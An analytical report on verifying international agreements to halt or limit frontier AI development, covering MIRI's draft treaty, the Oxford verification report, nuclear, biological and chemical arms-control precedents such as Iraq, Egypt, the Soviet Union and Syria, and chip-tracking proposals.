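| Test before release | No | Some models that once needed tests fall below the threshold | Only as a hint that the threshold is out of date |
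| Limit training runs | No | The company can match a run of up to twice the limit | Only as a hint that the limit is out of date |
| Ban transfers to third parties | Only if the new employer is in a third country and the ban covers know-how | A non-party gains the method | Yes, they show the move, though not the teaching |
| Restrict research | Probably, if the method counts as restricted | Restricted work continues in a new place | Yes, they show whom to interview |

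### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft agreement that combines training limits, transfer bans and research restrictions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They think superintelligence built with methods similar to today's could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

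| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

For a run in the monitored range, the state must report all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the code may use only whitelisted techniques. The Technical Body can request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the results are worrying.

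These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Existing models have a separate rule because anyone can already lawfully download the weights of many strong ones. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop large modifications.

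Distillation would often need no permission. Epoch AI considers 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek's R1 output enough for it. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that output takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold. The draft allows this kind of spread because its main purpose is to stop the best models from getting better, and a student model is rarely much better than its teacher.

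States would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling.

Better algorithms would undermine these numbers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to maintain the same control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the rule would cover many home computers after about four years. A December 2025 post by MIRI suggested that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year, in which case the rule would reach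 home computers in about one year. These rates come from a period when laboratories could run any experiment they could afford, and they might be slower under a limit.

To prevent this erosion, the draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The Technical Body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which states must monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent. States would also have to refrain from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, although most of these channels are lawful today.

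The engineer could therefore still move abroad, but explaining the method to new colleagues might be illegal. That depends on whether halving the compute counts as reducing it "dramatically", which the Technical Body would have to decide. MIRI adds that the duty not to assist would still apply to people who move to countries outside the agreement, and that they would still risk arrest for prohibited work there.

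To verify all this, each state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. The United States and China would also interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because few people have the skills that matter. Six leading developers name a total of 2,708 contributors in their papers and announcements, from which Scher and colleagues estimate that top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The critical group stays small only as long as its skills don't spread, so verification depends partly on the restrictions working.

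The whitelist provides a second check, because inspectors who find an unfamiliar technique in the code for a monitored run have evidence of restricted research. They would see nothing in runs below 10²² FLOP, though, and Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative to today's methods might involve only a few researchers with common hardware. The draft also allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. But these need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

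AI models could also do the research. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would get harder the longer capabilities advanced.

### Objections to the draft

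A ban on publishing and teaching would demand a lot of universities. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt would fail without it. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let capabilities improve through the other. A steady threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year would give some warning, but a sudden gain might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years' progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

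They hope the restrictions will hardly affect fields outside AI, though they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. They cite as a precedent the American rule that treats some nuclear information as secret from its creation, even in private hands. The constitutionality of that rule remains unresolved.

This reply explains why a halt needs research restrictions, but not how to set a workable boundary for them. The draft leaves that to the Technical Body, whose head could change the boundary immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A lecturer's topic could go from permitted to prohibited overnight. Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this danger and propose safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency, but they think superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

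A halt would also deprive safety researchers of more capable models that might help with their work. Scher and colleagues doubt that such help would solve the problem in time. Early systems might not be good enough at safety research, and more capable ones would be riskier to build and might not be trustworthy.

They agree that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as joint declarations and notices of large training runs. MIRI replies that the lack of political will is often real "right up until it suddenly isn't", for example after a crisis. That is possible, but delay could weaken the agreement. Scher and colleagues judged their proposal technically sufficient if states implemented it in late 2025. If compute needs have kept falling threefold a year, a training run at the proposed compute ceiling today can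 produce about as capable a model as a run three times as large could have produced then.

### Chips and knowledge as things to control

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to control some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this difference by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect violations. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is deep, inspectors who check one thing also see many others, so proving compliance gives away secrets.

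Agreements face the worst conditions when a technology's peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated, because states then need intrusive inspections and have the most to lose from allowing them. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

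The same argument applies to AI agreements, although the important difference there is often between permitted and forbidden work rather than civilian and military work. AI chips are fairly easy to recognise by features that Scher and colleagues mention, their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, and their use is deeply integrated. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks its workload could learn how a laboratory trains its models or how quickly a state could mobilise its compute. A limit on the number of chips should therefore be easier to agree on than a limit on their use.

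Knowledge is harder to verify on both counts. The same training method can improve a medical model or a forbidden general-purpose model, and knowing the method doesn't reveal which one an engineer is working on. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it is to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work. Machine-learning skills are also used across the economy, and asking engineers what they had taught their colleagues would mean asking for their employers' trade secrets.

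The few hundred people with experience of the very largest training runs are a partial exception. Few employers need that experience, and career histories often show who has it. An agreement about where these people work would resemble one about chips in that verifiers could count people without asking what they know.

### What the Oxford report considers verifiable

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides possible agreements into five families and rates six examples.

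| Family | Example | Verifiable today (July 2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Combine resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
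| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals would work even in bad conditions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checks as well as large ones. They also assumed that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same compute yields much more capability, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Finally, they assumed that treaties may have to cover this secret work, so verification has to prove compliance while protecting secrets.

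Tests before release and limits on training runs both depend on rules for data centres. Of the examples, these rules improve most, with the answer changing from "no" to "yes". That change would require either new verification hardware or security features already in some chips, plus a neutral data centre that both sides trust. The report says a few years of intense work might be enough. If governments started at the end of 2026 and needed the full five years, they would have a working system at the end of 2031. Even then, the system would verify compliance with the rules, not whether they achieved their purpose, since better algorithms could still make permitted runs dangerous.

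Incident notices are closest to the emergency example, but a duty to report is a smaller commitment than a system for detecting and responding to emergencies, and states could adopt it without full verification. None of the six examples bans sharing knowledge or restricts research. The agreements in the knowledge family are promises to share, and the "political limits" on them mean that the sender must tolerate the risk of misuse, because the recipient cannot easily prove that it will use the knowledge only as agreed. A ban would be harder to verify because both the sender and the recipient would have reason to hide the transfer. Harack and colleagues think states could set up checks on people fairly quickly, but consider these checks too unreliable and too great a security risk to support an agreement alone.

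## How did arms control deal with research and trade that were legal?

Governments faced a similar problem with treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, a vaccine plant can grow anthrax, and pesticides are made with some of the same ingredients as nerve agents. Governments let most of this research and trade go on and tried to catch the part that led to weapons.

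### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Under this treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. Iraq declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its Tuwaitha research centre, and inspectors visited them twice a year. Thorne (1992), one of the inspectors who went there after the Gulf War, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

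Iraq was working on a nuclear bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Davis and Kay, two more of the post-war inspectors, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991.

For its main method of enriching uranium, Iraq chose the path "most completely described in the scientific literature" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A bomb needs uranium with a high share of the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Iraq separated it with calutrons, machines that American physicists invented during the Manhattan Project. A calutron shoots a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply, so the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. The United States dropped the method once it had a better one, and much of the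 data became public.

The programme's people and parts were just as ordinary. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have led it, had studied physics at Manchester and Imperial College London. Davis and Kay write that any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics for a calutron without a special licence. The magnets needed iron pieces several metres across, so Iraq's state electricity company ordered rough castings from a European foundry, and Iraqi factories machined them to shape. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings of the first full-scale plant, at Tarmiya, and Iraq reused the plans for a second plant.

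Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, later said that in 1984 an Iraqi agent used a friend's student card to get into a library at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied about 300 reports on subjects such as magnets and ion sources. Iraq also picked out a 1989 conference on detonation in Portland, Oregon, as a place to find contacts and suppliers. Albright and O'Neill (1999) warn in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* that Hamza's written report was deficient and the interviews inconsistent, so the details are uncertain.

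Hamza also mentioned failures. An Iraqi institute sent ten students to Arizona to study lasers, and none of them came back. Much of the literature was unhelpful, and buying equipment was easier than installing it and keeping it running. Iraq had obtained a calutron design through lawful channels, but it still had to learn how to build the machines. It began work on them in 1982. When the war started nine years later, the Tarmiya plant had eight working separators out of a planned 70 and had enriched only about 600 grams of uranium, to an average of 4%.

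Parts of the programme were unlawful. Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges, for which it obtained leaked European designs and large amounts of export-controlled steel and machinery. It secretly made a few grams of plutonium in a safeguarded reactor, which broke its agreement with the IAEA.

### What the inspectors missed

Some of Iraq's concealment was legal under the nuclear safeguards rules of the time. The most detailed account of those rules is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory history. Inspectors could normally visit only agreed points inside declared facilities. States did not have to report research or manufacturing that involved no nuclear material, and suppliers did not have to report equipment exports. A state did not have to declare a new plant until 180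 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq was under no firm obligation to mention several large plants still under construction. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was not pure enough to come under the reporting rules.

The IAEA had the power to demand a special inspection elsewhere, but its officials regarded this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case, and no government gave them one. In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges, but they did not pass the evidence to the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this was partly because the evidence did not point to a particular site.

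The programme was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council, in April 1991, gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The first team noticed that Tarmiya had a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's statement that the site made transformers. Experts who had worked on the American calutrons then studied the team's photographs, while a defector described a huge calutron project. Reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left.

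On June 28, inspectors arrived at a military camp without warning. Guards kept them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues followed the convoy and photographed the magnets it was carrying, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later, Iraq declared its enrichment programmes.

Even then, experts disagreed about how close Iraq had been to a bomb. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 1991 that knowledgeable people expected a full test by the end of that year. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who had access to archives, wrote in War on the Rocks that Iraq would most likely have had weapons in the mid-1990s. Inspectors who found a secret AI project would probably also find it easier to prove it existed than to determine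 how far it had got.

Iraq's Tarmiya site had a 175-megawatt substation, about forty times what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would draw over three months. At least one government had suspected the site before the Gulf War, but the first inspection team went there looking for centrifuges. Hardly anyone expected calutrons, because experts considered them obsolete. Iraq had improved them with microprocessors and fibre-optic controls, which 1940s engineers did not have. The physicist André Gsponer, in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), recalls concluding as early as 1979 that Iraq meant to use them, but he did not write a report on it until 1995. AI inspectors who look only for the usual way of training large models could similarly miss a different method.

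Nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect, an advantage AI inspectors would lack. In Iraq, the IAEA began wiping surfaces and analysing single dust particles to find out what people had processed nearby. In 1992, similar samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not once as it had declared. Chips hold no residue of the models they have trained, and operators can delete their logs. A bomb also needs kilograms of enriched uranium however good its designers are, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given model needs.

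Chips, like Iraq's magnets, are the part of a project that can't be copied from a document. Iraq could get the calutron's design from a library, but it still needed 50-ton magnets, a substation and years of work, all of which gave other governments a chance to notice what it was doing.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA's members spent six years working out how inspectors could look for undeclared activity. The result was the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that does so must report much more than nuclear material.

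| Activity | What the state reports | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | General description and location, even if the work is abroad | Full duty |
| Private research of this kind on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste | General description and location, if the work is in the country | "Every reasonable effort" |
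| Theoretical or basic research | Nothing | Exempt |
| Manufacture of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Scale of operations at each location | Full duty |
| Exports of listed equipment and materials | What, how much, when and to where, every quarter | Full duty |
| Fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, including research | General plans, once the authorities approve them | Full duty |

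The duty to declare research without nuclear material matters because engineers normally spend years building and testing centrifuge rotors before they put any uranium in them. Research is therefore one of the earliest signs of a secret programme. The protocol covers only work on developing a process or system, such as enrichment or a reactor, and exempts basic research and work on medical, agricultural and some industrial uses. Calutron research at Tuwaitha would have been reportable under these rules, but a professor's paper on how ions behave in magnetic fields would not.

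Private research caused the most trouble in the negotiations. In a second volume of the Brookhaven history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) report that Germany objected in 1995 that many separate organizations in industry and science planned and funded this research, and that most of them did not have to register with the state. It wanted the duty to report to be subject to national law. The IAEA's staff replied that states could then pass laws to avoid reporting. The negotiators settled on a full duty to report government research and a weaker one for private research.

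The same compromise would work badly for AI, because private companies do most of the frontier work. If negotiators copied the protocol's wording, the strict duty would apply to government laboratories and the weak one to companies like OpenAI and Moonshot. The exemption for basic research would also be hard to apply. Turning a physics paper into an enrichment plant takes a factory and many years, but a laboratory that tests a new training method on a small model can often try it on a large one by renting more chips. A rule based on the purpose of the research would exempt much important work, perhaps including the compute-saving method that the engineer took abroad.

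Export reports let the IAEA check one state's account against another's. If a supplier reports selling equipment to a country, the IAEA can ask that country to confirm the sale within 60 days. But the protocol's negotiators left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. They also dropped an IAEA proposal that states report imports as well as exports and that inspectors verify them. Iraq's rough iron castings might therefore still have escaped notice. AI chips are dual-use goods, so an AI agreement would have to go further than the protocol did. The export lists also cover only equipment and materials, so export reports need not include training in how to use them.

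Inspectors gained much more access. They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting that site. They can also take environmental samples at any other location they name. If the state cannot let them in, it must help them get the information nearby or in some other way. States can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but inspectors must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is going on.

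These rights would have made it much riskier for Iraq to hide a bomb programme in the buildings next door. They are weaker away from nuclear sites, where inspectors can ask to visit a declared research laboratory only if they have a question about the state's declaration or find an inconsistency in it. The protocol also forbids them to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

Rosenthal and colleagues think the other states would not have agreed to the protocol if the five recognised nuclear powers had been unwilling to accept parts of it themselves. The United States accepted all of its measures, but China and Russia accepted only those related to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have mostly used the inspections to check that others do not catch up. An AI agreement between the United States and China would require China to accept inspections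 of its own most advanced work. China did not accept this under the protocol, which offers little guidance on how to achieve it.

### Egypt's published papers

Egypt had not adopted the Additional Protocol, but its ordinary safeguards agreement required it to report nuclear material. Published papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority pointed to material and experiments missing from Egypt's declarations, and the IAEA followed up in 2004. In February 2005, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium compounds and metal, and experiments in which its scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium.

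ElBaradei called the failures "a matter of concern". But inspectors found no sign of a weapons programme, and Egypt had either stopped the work or placed it under monitoring, according to a summary by the Arms Control Association. The researchers were probably not trying to hide anything, since they had put their names on the papers.

Poor administration may explain part of it. Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country, according to an IAEA report quoted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2009). ElBaradei's earlier report, from 2005, had left this out. The commentary also criticizes the IAEA for being slow to tell its board about particles of highly enriched uranium found in Egypt in 2007. States that use an international inspectorate depend on what it decides to tell them and when.

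The papers were useful because the IAEA could compare them with Egypt's declaration. A paper on irradiating uranium is ordinary science, but these papers were evidence because Egypt had promised to report all such material and had not declared the material they described. Papers on AI training could be useful in the same way if states had to declare large training runs, because a paper that mentioned an undeclared run would immediately raise questions. Without that duty, the paper would show only that a laboratory had trained a model.

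This method is much better at catching careless states than determined ones, because a government that wants to hide a project can tell its scientists not to publish. A sudden silence can also be a clue, and Soviet physicists noticed when American journals stopped printing work on nuclear fission. AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so their silence would be weaker evidence of a hidden project.

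### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same microbes and fermenters remain legal for medicine and defence, and the convention has no inspectorate.

Instead, states have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, since 1987. Six forms cover laboratories and defence research, outbreaks of disease, policies on publishing research, national laws, past weapons programmes, and vaccine plants. A seventh, Form D, covered contacts between scientists, such as conferences and exchanges. It was the closest any of these treaties came to reporting how knowledge spreads. The parties deleted it in 2011, when anyone could look up most conferences online.

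Participation has improved but is still far from complete. The head of the convention's support unit told a 2025 meeting in Geneva that a record 113 states had reported in 2024, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). That is about 60% of the 189 parties listed in doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*. By mid-August 2025, 102 states had reported for that year, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. Thirty-five states had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020.

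Few people read the reports. About 65% of the states that reported in 2025 let only other parties see theirs. In a survey of around 60 officials who prepare the forms, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. Much like Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, many of these officials also lacked the legal power to demand information from the ministries and laboratories that had it.

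The support unit's head stressed that the forms are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues consider them promising but list similar weaknesses, including doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. An AI agreement that began with voluntary reports on laboratories, publications and conferences would probably have the same problems. Such reports would still let honest governments explain themselves and would show which states keep reporting, but they would not help against a state that lies.

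### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents, but it was expanding its biological weapons programme while the treaty was coming into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medicines for civilian use. By most accounts the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet government did not disclose the programme on the yearly forms when they began in 1987.

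The first strong clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a nearby military site, but nobody outside the country could prove it, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who looked into the case, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

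Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and the next year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Outsiders could see the buildings from above throughout, but they could not tell whether the staff inside were making vaccines or weapons.

This suggests that governments should not count on large secrets leaking quickly. Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and Iraq kept the core of a programme with 27,000 employees hidden for most of a decade. A secret AI project could be much smaller if, as Scher and colleagues estimate, only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier work. But many AI researchers have worked abroad and have friends at foreign companies, which was rare for Soviet weapons scientists.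 That gives them more chances to talk and their governments a reason to keep them at home.

From 1995, the parties negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the convention. The talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still says it regrets the failure. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with a mandate that includes compliance and verification (UNIDIR, 2026). The group was due to meet for the ninth time in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

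*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) uses case studies to compare the Biological Weapons Convention with nuclear, chemical and export-control agreements. The paper's lessons for AI include the need for robust verification and for ways to adapt to rapid technical change. The convention has done badly at both, since it has no inspectors and its reporting forms have hardly changed since 1991. Its parties have been trying to add verification for more than thirty years, which is a reason for AI negotiators not to postpone it until after a treaty is signed.

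### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has both a broad ban and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating drinking water but counts as a chemical weapon when put in a bomb.

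Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, and sets amounts above which factories must declare them.

| Chemicals | Examples | Declaration above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams for medical, pharmaceutical and other research | All declared facilities |
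| Schedule 2, with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most, less for the most toxic | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3, made in large amounts | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

Inspectors give the most attention to the most dangerous chemicals. Far too many factories make Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals for inspectors to visit them all, so the OPCW picks some by a weighted lottery. This means a company cannot predict when it will be inspected, and a government need not take an inspection as an accusation. Small laboratories that make less than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year for research or medicine are exempt from declarations and inspections, so the convention, like the Additional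 Protocol, leaves most academic science alone.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy much of this. They could set low thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of training and higher ones for ordinary work, and use a lottery to choose which declared data centres to inspect. But compute thresholds would need constant revision, while chemical thresholds can stay the same for decades because a tonne of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard gas today as it did in 1997.

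The purpose test would be harder to copy for AI. A chemical factory that holds 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and has no customers for it looks suspicious. But a company with 50,000 chips can truthfully say that it is training a general-purpose model, and that model may be able to help both doctors and hackers. The test would work better for quantities of chips than for the abilities of models. For example, inspectors could ask why a company that claims to run a small translation service has enough chips to train a frontier model.

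Syria's case shows what chemical weapons inspectors can miss. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and their samples contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were linked to chemical weapons, although Syria had declared fewer than 30.

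The other case is Russia, which finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. The Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents in secret, and the parties didn't add any of them to the schedules until 2019. Using one as a weapon was already illegal under the purpose test, but factories had no specific duty to declare small amounts. An AI agreement that restricted only listed training methods would be easy to get around with a new method. A broader ban would make the new method illegal, but inspectors would still have to know what to look for.

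In both cases, the decisive evidence came from the use of the weapons. Poison gas leaves victims and chemical traces, which investigators can examine in a laboratory. A government could use a secretly trained model for years, to find weaknesses in foreign software or to speed up its own research, without leaving any evidence of the training run.

The convention's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and that party has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access to protect secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead let the United States or China block an inspection alone.

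No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To do so, a government has to accuse another in public and perhaps reveal the source of its suspicions. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the other state appears innocent even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The IAEA's special inspections have a similar history. The agency never requested one in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and when it requested one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, the OPCW has carried out thousands of routine industry inspections, which require no accusation.

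## Can counting chips and training runs make up for knowledge that cannot be tracked?

An engineer can take knowledge of a training method to an employer abroad, but that employer still needs chips to use it. This is why most proposals for verifying AI agreements track compute. Very few companies can make the best AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

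Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) think counting chips would intrude less on everyone else than tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up too little space. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Baker and colleagues don't expect chip counting to work forever either. How long it works depends on how many chips escape the count and how quickly better methods reduce the number a forbidden project needs.

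Baker and colleagues' framework divides verification into four tasks. Verifiers must establish that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the task verifiers do worst, so the whole system is roughly as good as their work on that task. A state could also do half of a forbidden job on hidden chips and half in a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting a lower threshold for each task, for example half the overall one.

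The framework covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and three on hardware (records made by the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters). The table shows how developed the main technical methods were by late 2026.

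| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Serial numbers, sales records, ordinary site visits | Access to foreign sites, records for many older chips |
| Remote location checks | Known technique, some support in current chips | Keys that a state cannot extract from a chip |
| Re-running declared jobs | Research protocols | A data centre that both sides trust, tests for faked histories |
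| Network taps | A published design | A working device, and taps between individual chips |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | Tests in a real data centre |
| On-chip records | Security features in commercial chips, small pilots | Protection against a state that has the chip in its hands |

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A register would track each new chip from the factory through testing, packaging and installation. States would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this almost immediately if they let inspectors in.

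The older chips are the hardest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

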